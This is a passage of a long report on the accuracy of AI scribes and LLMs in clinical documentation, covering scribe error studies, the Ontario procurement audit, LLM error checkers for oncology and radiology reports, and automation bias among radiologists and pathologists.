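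The patient comes to no harm that day, because the oncologist orders the drugs in a separate system and leaves out the oxaliplatin infusion. Three weeks later, a colleague covering the clinic reads the last note, which describes mild numbness, normal sensation and a plan to continue CAPOX, and orders oxaliplatin. A pharmacist might notice the missed infusion and ask about it. But if the system deleted the recording after a week, as in Amsterdam, nobody can check what the oncologist said.

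The error may also spread by itself. DeepScribe, which sells a scribe for oncology, advertises that its software brings forward details from previous visits and adapts them to the current conversation. A tool with that feature could put "continue CAPOX" into the next draft. Anyone who later opened the chart would find two notes that agreed, although both came from one misheard word.

### The UC Davis pilot

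The most useful figures on real visits come from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) followed 31 physicians who used a scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024. They asked each physician to rate 20 of their own drafts, ten on each of two days. Most rated fewer, for a total of 356. For each error, the physician scored the harm it could cause if nobody corrected it, from 0 (negligible) to 5 (serious and imminent).

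| Type of error | Drafts affected, of 356 | Drafts with this error rated 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 64 (18.0%) | 7 |
| Hallucination | 41 (11.5%) | 9 |
| Real information recorded wrongly or attributed to the wrong person | 33 (9.3%) | 5 |
| Bias against a vulnerable group | 4 (1.1%) | 2 |

About two-thirds of the drafts had no errors, and most of the errors were mild or moderate. But 19 drafts, or 5.3%, contained at least one error rated 4 or 5. One of these drafts contained an incorrect instruction for the patient to stay on the current dose of metformin. Another left out a CT scan that the physician had discussed, and a third left out the patient's account of weight loss and fatigue, which would matter a great deal in a patient who might have cancer.

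Hallucinations were less common than omissions but more often rated dangerous. Physicians gave the top two scores to 9 of the 41 hallucinations and 7 of the 64 omissions, although these numbers are too small for a firm comparison.

The scribe's vendor also supplied data on how much the physicians edited the notes. Across the 960 notes with usable data, they changed a median of 9% of the words, and they left 143 notes (14.9%) exactly as the AI had written them. Editing varied widely between physicians. One changed an average of 1.9% of the words, and another changed 69.3%.

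Like an unedited contour, an unedited note may be correct. If serious errors were as common in those 143 notes as in the rated drafts, about eight of the notes would have entered the chart with a serious error. The true number could be lower, because physicians probably edited the worst drafts more. Counting changed words doesn't show whether physicians caught the serious errors either. A physician can remove the only dangerous error in a note by correcting one number, or rewrite half the note for style and leave the wrong number in place.

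The physicians in the pilot were all volunteers. None were oncologists, and three-quarters worked in family practice or internal medicine. They rated severity by their own judgement and counted as an "omission" anything they would have included had they written the note themselves, so the count partly reflects personal preference. It is probably too low, though, because the physicians rated their drafts a median of 3.9 hours after the visit, usually from memory, and couldn't report missing remarks they had forgotten.

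### Why an omission is harder to spot

Biro (2025) points out in *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* that readers catch an invention by recognising that a sentence on the screen is wrong, but have to recall what is missing to catch an omission. The paper adds that recall gets harder when a clinician sees several patients before checking the notes.

In the bowel cancer example, the oncologist could spot and delete the metformin because it appeared in the note. Nothing in the note showed that the patient's difficulty with buttons had been left out. That difficulty was the best evidence that the numbness was more than mild, so without it the wrong plan looked reasonable.

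Biro's experiment suggests that a closer check can find errors in most scribe drafts. Researchers edited recordings of 11 real outpatient visits, at least one of them in oncology, into scripts. Medical residents and researchers then read the scripts aloud to two commercial scribes, and the residents checked the resulting 44 drafts. They found errors in 31 drafts (70%). Of the 127 errors, 88 were omissions and only 10 were additions.

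About a third of the drafts at UC Davis had an error. The residents had just read a script aloud and were looking for mistakes, whereas the UC Davis physicians rated drafts between other duties. The products and visits also differed, so memory explains only some of the gap in error rates.

Reported hallucination rates depend just as much on how researchers define a hallucination. Maxim Topaz and colleagues note in *Beyond human ears* that some studies report rates of only 1–3%. Some researchers count only factual inaccuracies, while others include inconsistencies and omissions. A vendor's figure of 1% and a hospital's figure of 11.5% could therefore both be accurate for the same software.

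### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

The Canadian province of Ontario tested scribes before recommending them to doctors, and approved them in spite of the results. Its procurement agency, Supply Ontario, gave every bidder the same two recordings of simulated visits. Medical professionals then compared the notes that the bidders sent back with the recordings. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) sets out what these evaluators recorded about the 20 products that won approval:

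- Nine fabricated information. Some added blood tests or a referral for therapy that nobody had mentioned, and there were notes with the finding "no masses found" although the recordings contained no such discussion.
- Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed.
- Seventeen missed key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two visits, and six of these missed them in both.

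Every approved product made at least one of these kinds of error. The figures are counts of products, so they don't show what share of notes would be wrong in practice. A scribe that failed once in two difficult recordings might do much better in ordinary visits. On the other hand, the bidders produced their notes offline and only had to sign a statement that they had not edited them. The auditors noted that a company could have run the recordings several times and submitted the best result.

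The scoring system explains how these products passed. Note accuracy was worth 20 of the 530 points (4%), and the approved products averaged 12 of those 20. A company's presence in Ontario was worth 159 points (30%). Bidders needed 371 points overall but no minimum on any single criterion. A company that scored zero for accuracy, system security and control of bias could still have earned up to 437 points.

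Supply Ontario agreed to set minimum scores in future but refused to give accuracy, security and bias more weight, arguing that the mandatory requirements in the first stage already covered them. In that stage, however, the companies had vouched for their own compliance.

People who work with scribes raised two main objections to the audit. The first is that the tests took place in 2024 and the software has improved since. Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped to develop a scribe for Alberta's health service, told Glauser that the older models were much less accurate than today's. The same is true of LLMs in general, so the Ontario figures are a poor guide to a product on sale now. The objection is weaker as a defence of the procurement, because Supply Ontario had the results when it approved the products. Scribes also still make errors. In October 2026 Meijer and de Jong described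 their scribe's record of medications as sometimes perfect and "sometimes plainly wrong". Testing the current versions on the same two recordings would show how much has changed.

The other objection is that physicians review the notes. Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (*Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes*, 2026) that every serious deployment assumes this. Canadian regulators hold the physician responsible for the final note. But the approved scribes did not require doctors to confirm that they had checked a draft, and Supply Ontario has promised only to study whether future contracts could require it. Such a confirmation would not prove that the doctor had read the draft. Doctors who do read it may also miss errors. In an experiment reported by Targeted Oncology (2026), oncology specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors planted in simulated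 documents.

### Eleven scribes and 18 clinicians

Error counts for AI scribes are more informative when their notes are compared with notes written by people. Ashok Reddy of the University of Washington and colleagues made this comparison for the US Veterans Health Administration in a study published in *Annals of Internal Medicine* in April 2026. According to UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026), they recorded five simulated primary care visits, and 11 AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from the audio. Thirty raters scored the notes without knowing who or what had written them. They used a modified version of the standard PDQI-9 instrument, giving each note up to five points for each of ten qualities, such as accuracy and thoroughness.

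The clinicians' notes scored higher in all five cases. epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026) gives the averages for three of them:

| Simulated visit | Clinicians, out of 50 | AI scribes, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Back pain, with background noise | 43.8 | 20.3 |
| Chest pain | 42.2 | 34.8 |
| Heart failure follow-up | 38.4 | 32.8 |

The scribes' notes trailed human notes most in thoroughness, by 1.23 points on a five-point scale, according to HealthDay's *ACP Lower Quality Scores Seen for AI Versus Human Generated Visit Notes* (2026). That fits the other evidence that omissions are the scribes' most common fault. The back pain result, from a single case, suggests that noise does serious damage.

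The comparison favored the humans, who wrote from a recording, with no patient in front of them and no others waiting. It also compared their finished notes with unedited AI drafts, though clinicians are supposed to edit a scribe's drafts. Taylor Anderson, a clinical informatics researcher, told Federal Practitioner that there is no current research on the edited note that goes into the chart.

Other comparisons have found a smaller gap or the opposite result. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used recordings of 97 real visits. Specialists who had not been at the visits wrote notes from the same audio and transcripts as the scribe. Reviewers gave the specialists' notes an average of 4.25 out of five and the AI's 4.20, but preferred the AI's note more often, by 47% to 39%. They found hallucinations in 31% of the AI's notes and 20%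 of the specialists'. All the researchers had ties to Suki, the company that makes the scribe. The study excluded recordings too poor to transcribe.

At Gold Coast, the scribe ran silently in five clinics while doctors wrote their notes as usual. The AI's notes scored 37.1 out of 40 and the doctors' 34.6, mainly because the AI's were more thorough and better organised. One clinician from the project team scored all 18 pairs, so this is weak evidence. But of the three comparisons, it is the only one that used human notes from working clinics, and the one in which the scribe did best. Clinicians probably write better notes than a scribe when they have unlimited time and a recording to replay, but they may not in a busy clinic.

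### Scribes in oncology clinics

Studies of ambient scribes in oncology mostly measure how much clinicians use them and whether they like them. Baldwin-Medsker, Chimonas and colleagues ran a four-month pilot with 31 clinicians at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a New York cancer centre (*Ambient artificial intelligence scribes in oncology*). The clinicians used the scribe in 620 of 4,449 outpatient visits (13.9%), including 21.1% of new visits but only 12.2% of follow-ups. Of the 18 who completed a survey, 11 had at least a moderate desire to keep it. In interviews, clinicians had varying views of how accurately it captured complex cases. The researchers did not report an error rate.

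The preference for new visits makes sense because a first appointment consists largely of the patient's story, which the microphone picks up. A follow-up in the middle of chemotherapy depends more on blood results, scan reports and the previous dose, much of which may never come up in conversation. The follow-up note also has to record any held drug or changed dose correctly.

The largest study, *Enhancing Oncology Documentation and Diagnosis Capture With Integrated AI Scribe* by Campetti, Arora and colleagues, followed DeepScribe's product in 17 US community oncology practices. It covered 215 physicians and 405,210 visits from before and after the practices began using the scribe. One of the five researchers worked for DeepScribe, and the other four worked for Flatiron Health, which owns the electronic record system that the scribe connects to. Both companies therefore had an interest in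 the result.

Visits with the scribe had 16% more recorded diagnoses. Patients with at least one diagnosis suggested by the AI had an average of 5.11 diagnoses, compared with 2.73 for other patients. They also had 17% more diagnosis codes linked to charges for the visit. DeepScribe (2025) presented the findings as proof of better documentation.

More diagnoses are an improvement only if the patients have the diseases. Clinicians accepted 35% of the AI's suggestions that they reviewed. The other 65% may have been wrong, or correct but irrelevant to the visit, and the researchers didn't separate the two. Sicker patients also have more conditions for the software to suggest, which could account for part of the difference between 5.11 and 2.73. The researchers did not explicitly evaluate the accuracy of the notes and relied on clinicians to ensure it.

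In the children's service that Talman and colleagues studied, clinicians used a scribe for 427 of 11,544 visits. Only six of the 29 clinicians used it more than twice. Those six expressed high confidence in it and did not report frequent omissions from treatment plans or statements attributed to the wrong person. However, they had chosen to keep using the tool, and they could report only the errors they had noticed.

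Brunner and colleagues came closest to measuring quality. They had 16 specialists, four of them in cancer and blood diseases, see actors playing patients while two ambient scribes drafted the notes. The cancer and blood specialists gave the drafts an average of 35.0 out of 50. They gave 3.2 out of five for freedom from hallucination, the lowest mark from any of the four specialties. The researchers had deliberately made some of the visits difficult, with interruptions and interpreters, and the overall differences between specialties could have been due to chance. The quality ratings also don't measure how many notes contained a wrong dose.

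None of these studies counted errors in notes from real oncology visits by comparing them with recordings. Biro's scripts included oncology, but the paper does not report results by specialty. An oncology department that wants an expected error rate has to measure its own or use one from family practice, where drug plans are usually simpler.

### Time saved and time spent checking

Clinicians have good reasons to want these tools. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports a trial that randomly assigned 238 physicians in 14 specialties to one of two scribes or to usual practice. Physicians using Nabla spent 9.5% less time writing notes than the control group, while those using Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved no measurable time. Burnout and workload scores improved somewhat with both scribes, though the researchers say this needs confirmation. Physicians reported clinically significant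 inaccuracies "occasionally", and there was one mild adverse event.

*Beyond Time Saved* cites a pooled analysis of 14 studies that found a moderate fall in documentation workload, but the studies were generally of low quality. In a multi-site US study described in Mass General Brigham's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time*, clinicians with a scribe spent about as much time on records outside working hours as those without one. At Gold Coast, 79% of the staff who answered a survey thought the scribe improved consultations by letting them focus on the patient, but 47% had seen it hallucinate details, including drug allergies, blood pressure readings and medications.

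Human notes set a low standard in some respects. Palm and colleagues' reviewers found unsupported content in a fifth of specialists' notes, and *Feasibility of Tailoring Artificial Intelligence–Assisted Ambient Scribes for Intensive Care Unit Rounds* describes omissions as particularly common in existing intensive care records. A scribe may well record a symptom that a tired oncologist would have forgotten by the evening. If a department's notes are late and sparse, using a scribe and carefully reviewing its notes could be a real improvement, even at UC Davis's error rates.

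An oncologist who writes the plan has to recall the decision, and is unlikely to write "continue CAPOX" ten minutes after holding the oxaliplatin. When reviewing a draft, the same oncologist can approve those words without recalling the decision. Meijer and de Jong were used to signing junior doctors' notes after a quick scan, but found this unsafe with AI drafts because they did not expect the kinds of mistakes the drafts contained. They now advise reading every line before signing, which adds time between patients.

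Reading the draft uses up some of the time the scribe saves. One Gold Coast doctor found a long passage in a draft and could not remember whether the conversation it described had taken place. The doctor trusted the draft and said that double-checking could take as long as writing the note. Andrews expects the time pressure to grow, because a clinic that buys a scribe for efficiency may fill the saved minutes with more patients.

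## Errors in oncology documents: do specialists notice them?

For a study published in *JCO Clinical Cancer Informatics* in 2026, Peter May, an oncologist in Munich, and colleagues planted errors in synthetic oncology documents and compared how many were found by specialists and by LLMs.

The errors affected diagnoses, treatment plans and laboratory data. Some, such as a wrong chemotherapy regimen or a laboratory value that did not match the rest of the document, could have changed a patient's care. Targeted Oncology reports that specialists found an average of 47.8% of the errors in complex discharge summaries, which are written to inform the next doctor about a patient's hospital stay. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro found 97.8%, OpenAI's o4-mini-high found 87.8%, and Gemma 3 27B, a smaller Google model that a hospital can run on its own computers, found 35.6%.

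An LLM working from the document alone can find an error only if the error contradicts the rest of the text or general medical knowledge. Gemini's score therefore suggests that a careful reader could have found nearly all of the planted errors, but the specialists missed about half.

The 47.8% is hard to interpret because Targeted Oncology's article does not give the number of specialists, the time they had, or how often they or the models flagged something that was correct. Specialists will find fewer errors with two minutes per summary than with twenty. False alarms matter too, because a model that flags every line will catch nearly every error.

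### Errors with no mark on the page

To find an error in a well-written document, the reader has to compare the text with something else. Suppose an LLM drafts a discharge summary for a patient with lymphoma who is receiving R-CHOP, a standard drug combination. This invented summary contains four errors:

| Error in the summary | How a reader could find it |
|---|---|
| The text describes a transfusion for a haemoglobin of 7.1 g/dL, but the results table lists 11.7 | Compare two parts of the summary |
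| The plan is R-CHOP every week | Know that the usual interval is three weeks |
| "Hepatitis B tests negative", although the laboratory found signs of a past infection | Open the laboratory report |
| A new lung nodule on the CT scan is missing | Open the scan report, or remember it |

The hepatitis error is dangerous because rituximab, the R in R-CHOP, can reactivate the virus. Most patients test negative, so a wrongly recorded negative result looks ordinary, and an oncologist could reread the summary without noticing the error.

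An LLM can also build on its own mistake. If it misreads a hepatitis test as negative, it may leave antiviral tablets and virus monitoring out of the plan. The summary is then consistent only because every part follows from the same error, but readers usually take consistency as a sign of careful work.

Planted errors may be easier to find than those that arise in practice. *MEDEC* (2024) introduced a public collection of clinical notes for testing error detection, in which the correct and incorrect versions of a note differ by one sentence. The rest of the note still fits the correct version, so it can reveal the error.

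Patients can sometimes catch errors that doctors can't detect from the note alone, because patients remember their own history. *MEDEC* cites a US survey in which one in five patients who had read a clinical note reported finding a mistake, most often in a current or past diagnosis. Of the patients who reported a mistake, 40% considered it serious.

### Why radiologists found more

In some similar tests, radiologists did much better than May's oncologists. Gertz, Dratsch and colleagues (2024), in *Potential of GPT-4 for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports*, used 200 reports containing 150 errors. Senior radiologists found 89.3% of the errors and less experienced readers found 80%, according to a review by Yi, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow*.

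Other researchers have used errors from real work. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection and Correction in Chinese Radiology Reports Using Large Language Models*, used reports that staff had later corrected. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, gave three radiologists 300 reports with 335 known errors.

| Study | Share of errors found by people | Share found by an LLM |
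|---|---|---|
| May and colleagues | Oncology specialists 47.8% | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97.8% |
| Gertz and colleagues | Senior radiologists 89.3%, others 80% | GPT-4 82.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Radiologists 78–80%, non-radiologists 66%, non-physicians 38% | DeepSeek-R1 83% |
| Wang and colleagues | Radiologists 45–67% | Qwen3 96% |

The types of error probably explain part of the gap. Gertz and colleagues included spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups. A reader can spot a misspelling without medical reasoning, and can spot a mix-up when a report puts a fracture on the left in one paragraph and on the right in the next. A wrong chemotherapy regimen can be harder to spot because it may conflict only with a biopsy result two pages earlier, or with nothing in the document.

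Radiology reports are also short. Radiologists took about a minute to check each one in Wang and colleagues' study, and between 109 and 193 seconds in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*. A discharge summary after a complicated cancer admission can be several pages long, with more values and dates to compare.

Familiarity with the material also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' study, non-radiologists did worse than radiologists. Even within oncology, a breast cancer specialist may not know the usual dose intervals for a myeloma drug. If May's team gave its readers documents from outside their field, that could have lowered their scores.

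The scoring rules also differed. Wang and colleagues counted an error as found only if the reader also assigned it to the correct one of five categories. A radiologist who noticed a contradiction but labelled it an omission got no credit. Under this rule, radiologists with ten, six and three years of experience scored 67%, 53% and 45%. These scores are close to the oncologists' 47.8%, so the higher figures elsewhere don't show that radiologists are better at finding errors.

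No study has given the same people both kinds of document under the same rules, so no one can say how much each factor contributes. But even the senior radiologists in the easiest of these tests missed about one error in ten. Routine review seems to miss errors too. Senior radiologists had already reviewed all 95,582 reports in Wang and colleagues' main collection, and 4.6% still contained an error visible in the text. Many of these errors were minor, such as a wrong word or a misnumbered conclusion.

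### When an LLM recommends the treatment

A clinician can check a note against the conversation or the chart, but checking a treatment recommendation requires guidelines, trial results and judgement, and specialists may disagree about the right answer.

In *Benchmarking GPT-5 in radiation oncology*, Dinç, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 60 cases based on real patients. Two physicians condensed each patient's record into a short history. GPT-5 then proposed a treatment plan, including the radiation dose and the areas to treat, and summarised it in two lines. Four senior radiation oncologists from one university hospital rated the summaries.

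GPT-5 scored an average of 3.24 out of four for correctness and 3.59 for completeness. Five of its 60 recommendations contained major errors, with three involving the wrong radiotherapy and two the wrong drug treatment. Another 14 had less serious faults, including one wrong radiation dose. The scores were highest for intermediate-risk prostate cancer (3.83) and lowest for rectal or anal cancer that had come back at the original site (2.33), where previous treatment limits the options.

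GPT-5 did better on a multiple-choice exam for trainee radiation oncologists, answering 92.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 78.8% for GPT-4. The exam listed the right answer among the options, whereas the patient cases required GPT-5 to produce a recommendation and pick out the details that mattered.

The raters flagged a hallucination in 24 of their 240 ratings (10%), but no two raters flagged the same patient's case. If each rater had flagged 10% of cases at random, about three cases would have received two or more flags. The 10% figure therefore reflects differences in how the raters applied the term more than how often GPT-5 invented something.

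The raters disagreed about one of the recommendations, which was for zoledronic acid, a bone-strengthening drug, at 4 mg every six months for three years. One rater called it a hallucination and the other three called it incorrect. Dinç and colleagues describe this as an osteoporosis schedule that is not recognised in oncology, but guidance from the American Society of Clinical Oncology includes it for reducing the risk of recurrence in postmenopausal women with early breast cancer. If GPT-5 suggested it for such a patient, the raters may have judged sound advice to be wrong.

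The test didn't measure whether a clinician would catch GPT-5's errors in practice. The raters knew they were judging an AI, and they scored only the two-line summaries, so an error elsewhere in a full plan would not have counted.

LLMs made more obvious inventions when they had to write a longer document. In *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance*, Knauer, Greß and colleagues (2026) described asking Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini-high in August 2025 to propose updates to the 2021 edition of a German guideline for peripheral T-cell lymphoma, a group of rare blood cancers. Both models could search the web. The official revision, published that October, contained 30 substantive changes. Gemini's proposals scored 36.7% against these changes and o4-mini-high's scored 40%, with half a point for each partial match.

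The models had to predict a committee's decisions, and the committee may have overlooked something, so a low match does not necessarily mean the models were wrong. The factual errors are better evidence. The o4-mini-high draft cited 12 studies that do not exist and misreported data from real studies 15 times. The same model was 99.2% accurate when the researchers asked it for facts about one named study at a time.

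The draft also became less accurate, reporting 11 of 13 trial results correctly in its first half but only 5 of 13 in its second. The numbers are small, but a specialist who checked the first few pages closely and skimmed the rest would have trusted the draft too much.

Where oncologists worked could affect whether they noticed some errors. In a guideline for German-speaking countries, the models presented belinostat and pralatrexate, two drugs approved in the US, as the current standard of care. An American oncologist might not have recognized this as an error.

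Both studies tested models from 2025, so newer models may well make fewer factual errors. But better models won't resolve the disagreements between specialists, which make it hard to count the remaining errors.

### Using a second LLM as a checker

The same models were more useful for proofreading. In December 2025, Knauer and colleagues used Gemini to list suspected errors in 28 recently updated oncology guidelines and o4-mini-high to filter the list. People then checked the remaining items and confirmed a median of 16.5 spelling, grammar and other formal errors per guideline.

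The models also flagged more serious mistakes that specialists had missed before the guidelines were published. One was in the formula for the Sokal score, which estimates risk in chronic myeloid leukaemia. The error could have made a high-risk patient appear low-risk and changed the first treatment. Checking the flags took 10 to 15 minutes per guideline. Nobody searched the guidelines separately for errors the models had missed, so the models' detection rate is unknown.

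Wang and colleagues could measure a detection rate because two senior radiologists had labelled every report. Qwen3, an open model from Alibaba, flagged 99% of the reports that contained errors, and 90% of its flags were correct. The researchers chose it after comparing five models on 10,000 Chinese radiology reports, where it did better than the newer GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

The errors in that study were mainly contradictions, slips and wrong words. LLMs have more trouble detecting statements that are plausible but clinically wrong. *GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70 fail to detect clinically relevant errors* describes a test on 1,024 falsified radiology reports, each with one planted error, such as an impossible finding or an inappropriate recommendation. Neither model found the errors reliably.

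Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, show that a high detection rate can mislead. They tested 15 open models on pairs of notes, one correct and one with an error. The models saw one note at a time and had to say whether it contained an error. Random guessing would get both notes in a pair right 25% of the time, and 13 of the 15 models did worse than that on average.

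One of them was Gemma 3 27B, the local model in May's study. It flagged 85% of the notes with errors, but also 79% of the correct ones. If 50 notes in 1,000 contained an error, it would flag about 43 of them and 750 correct notes. Only about one flag in 18 would be right, and clinicians would soon stop reading the flags.

The models often found the relevant sentence but misjudged it. On one English test set, when a model flagged both notes in a pair, it cited the relevant sentence in both 38% of the time on average. Zhang and Beheshti tested only one proprietary model, GPT-5 mini, and none of the larger ones. It judged both notes correctly in 42.3% of pairs on the same test set, more than any of the open models.

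Extra steps can reduce false alarms when an LLM looks for errors in radiology reports. In *Improving Radiology Report Error Detection Using a Multipass Large Language Model*, Yi and colleagues had an LLM extract information from each report, look for errors and then check the errors it had flagged. The share of flags that were right rose from 6.3% to 15.9%, so more than five in six were still wrong.

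Specialists can disagree about whether a flagged error is real. In *Generative Large Language Models Trained for Detecting Errors in Radiology Reports* (2025), two radiologists reviewed 200 reports that a model had flagged. The model was right about 50% of the time if both radiologists had to confirm the error (99 reports), and about 82% of the time if one was enough (163 reports).

In *Error Detection for PET/CT Radiology Reports*, Warr, Anthony and colleagues (2026) trained compact language models to detect errors, using a collection of 30,633 cancer scan reports, and compared them with three open LLMs, including Gemma 3 27B. They concluded that training on this type of report mattered more than model size, so an error checker doesn't have to be large. That is useful for hospitals that can't send patient data to an outside company, though the test used synthetic errors.

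Synthetic tests also don't show how often serious errors occur in practice. *Physician- and Large Language Model-Generated Hospital Discharge Summaries* compared physician and LLM summaries of 100 hospital stays. The LLM's summaries were more likely to contain errors, but their overall potential for harm was low. A checker that is very good at finding planted chemotherapy errors may mostly flag trivial ones in a real clinic.

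May's experiment compared specialists with LLMs, so it doesn't show how well a specialist would do with an LLM's help. The specialist might reject a correct flag or accept a wrong one. If the LLM reports no errors, the specialist could also read less carefully, which is a form of automation bias.

### Omissions need the source

A checker that sees only the finished note can't find information that was left out unless the rest of the note hints at it. Wang and colleagues report that Qwen3 found 96% of omissions, but they counted only mismatches between two parts of a report, such as a nodule that appears in the findings but not in the conclusion. They did not count findings missing from the whole report, because nobody could have identified those without looking at the scan.

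This limitation matters most for ambient scribes. In Biro's test of two scribes, 88 of the 127 errors were omissions. A checker with access only to the notes that found 97.8% of the other 39 errors but none of the omissions would catch 38 of the 127, or 30%.

A checker that also had the transcript could do much better. In the earlier bowel cancer example, it could see that the patient had trouble with buttons and that nobody had mentioned an examination, although the note recorded one. But the transcript also had "actually" where the oncologist said "oxali", so without the audio the checker might not realise that the oncologist had decided to hold the drug.

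## Mammograms: when radiologists follow a wrong AI score

Experiments suggest that many radiologists don't search a mammogram for cancer as they would without AI support. They could, because they still have the image on the screen, whereas an oncologist checking an AI-written note may no longer have the conversation it came from.

For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with what appeared to be an AI's suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for breast imaging findings. Category 2 means benign, category 3 means probably benign but needing another look in some months, and category 4 means suspicious enough for a biopsy. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were deliberately wrong. The group sizes below come from *AI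 Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release by RSNA, the society that published the study.

| Experience | Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. Experience made a difference only when the suggestion was wrong, so a department that tested its staff with an AI that was working well could easily miss this difference. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

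The size of the drop is uncertain. According to Diagnostic Imaging, the researchers acknowledged that they did not compare the results with readings done without AI. If the 12 mammograms were unusually hard, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong anyway. The figure for very experienced readers comes from five people. A wrong category also isn't always harmful, since categories 4 and 5 both lead to a biopsy, but confusing 2 with 4 changes whether a woman has one. The AI gave 12 wrong suggestions in 40, far more than a hospital would tolerate. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, treats simulated reading experiments as a source of hypotheses, not proof.

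### Wrong flags and missing flags

*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer experiment that did include reading without AI. Ten NHS screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases alone. Six weeks later they read the same cases with Lunit's software, which marks suspicious areas and gives them scores of up to 100. The researchers chose the cases so that the AI would often be wrong. It missed 14 cancers and flagged 14 normal mammograms.

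On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% without the software to 39% with it. The readers saw the same images both times, so the difficulty of the cases can't explain the drop. Missing something because the AI did not flag it is called an error of omission.

Following a wrong flag is an error of commission. But on the 14 normal mammograms that the AI flagged, the same readers' median specificity (the share of healthy cases they correctly passed) rose from 21% without the AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these cases, in which six of the ten readers marked something suspicious when reading alone, but only two did so with the AI. The AI had placed three marks on the images with low scores (35, 35 and 10), which may well have reassured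 the readers.

Both results have another possible explanation. Everyone read without AI first, so if the readers had become less inclined to recall women by the second round, for whatever reason, they would have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. The study would have needed half the readers to start with the AI to rule this out.

Still, an omission is probably harder to correct than a false alarm, because only a false alarm comes with a mark showing the reader where to look. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists in France read mammograms that a first reader, either a person or an AI, had already marked. They removed 193 of the first readers' 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first readers had missed (38%), with each breast counted separately.

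Omissions also do more harm than false alarms in screening, because a false alarm usually ends with further tests, whereas a missed cancer may grow until the next screening. The equipment upgrade in Scotland raised the AI's scores, but an upgrade that lowers them causes more omissions. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna, warned in an editorial that even experienced radiologists who are used to a good AI may overlook a change in its performance after a software update (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*).

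### Why radiologists follow the AI

Radiologists are usually right to follow the AI score. In the Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, according to Sánchez's review. Interval cancers were no more common with AI, at 1.55 per 1,000 compared with 1.76. If radiologists had been missing many cancers that the AI failed to flag, the interval cancer rate should have risen, unless the extra cancers found with the AI's help made up for it.

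AI also changes where radiologists look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, Gommers, Verboom and colleagues tracked the eyes of 12 radiologists as they read 150 examinations, half of them with cancer. With AI support, the radiologists looked directly at 9.5% of the breast instead of 11.1%, and spent 5.4 seconds on the cancers instead of 4.4. Their AUC rose from 0.93 to 0.97. Looking at less of the breast is efficient if the AI has marked the right place, but otherwise it risks missing a cancer.

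The reduction in search seems too small to explain Taib's result by itself. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' eyes paused on 0.44 spots per second instead of 0.47, a difference of less than one pause over a 25-second reading. Some readers may have looked straight at the cancer and judged it harmless because the AI had not marked it.

AI errors are rare, which makes it hard to stay alert for them. At the rates found in Grampian, a radiologist who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see about 40 cancers, and the recalibrated AI would miss three or four of them. The radiologist would need about four years to encounter as many cancers the AI missed as Taib's readers did in 60 cases, and might not learn of those misses until years later. AHRQ, the US agency for research on healthcare quality, notes that people monitor automated systems less well when those systems are highly reliable.

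This makes it hard to predict from an experiment what happens in a clinic. Frequent AI errors may make readers more cautious, in which case the experiments understate the problem. But readers may also take less care when no patient depends on the answer, which would make the experiments overstate it.

Anchoring can mislead even a reader who searches the whole image. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measured this in 28 pathology experts, who estimated what percentage of the cells in a tissue image were tumour cells. They did so alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The standard measure of anchoring is the weight of advice:

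*weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)*

Suppose a pathologist first estimates that 20% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 40%, and the pathologist settles on 30%. The pathologist has moved 10 points across a 20-point gap, so the weight given to the AI's estimate is 0.5. Direct DNA sequencing needs at least 25% tumour cells, so if the true figure is 20%, the pathologist has approved a sample in which the test may miss a mutation.

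On a closely related measure, the experts averaged 0.51, meaning they moved about halfway towards the AI. That average alone isn't evidence of a mistake, because moving halfway is sensible if the adviser is independent and about as good as you are. The problem is that the experts also moved towards the AI when it was wrong, though by less.

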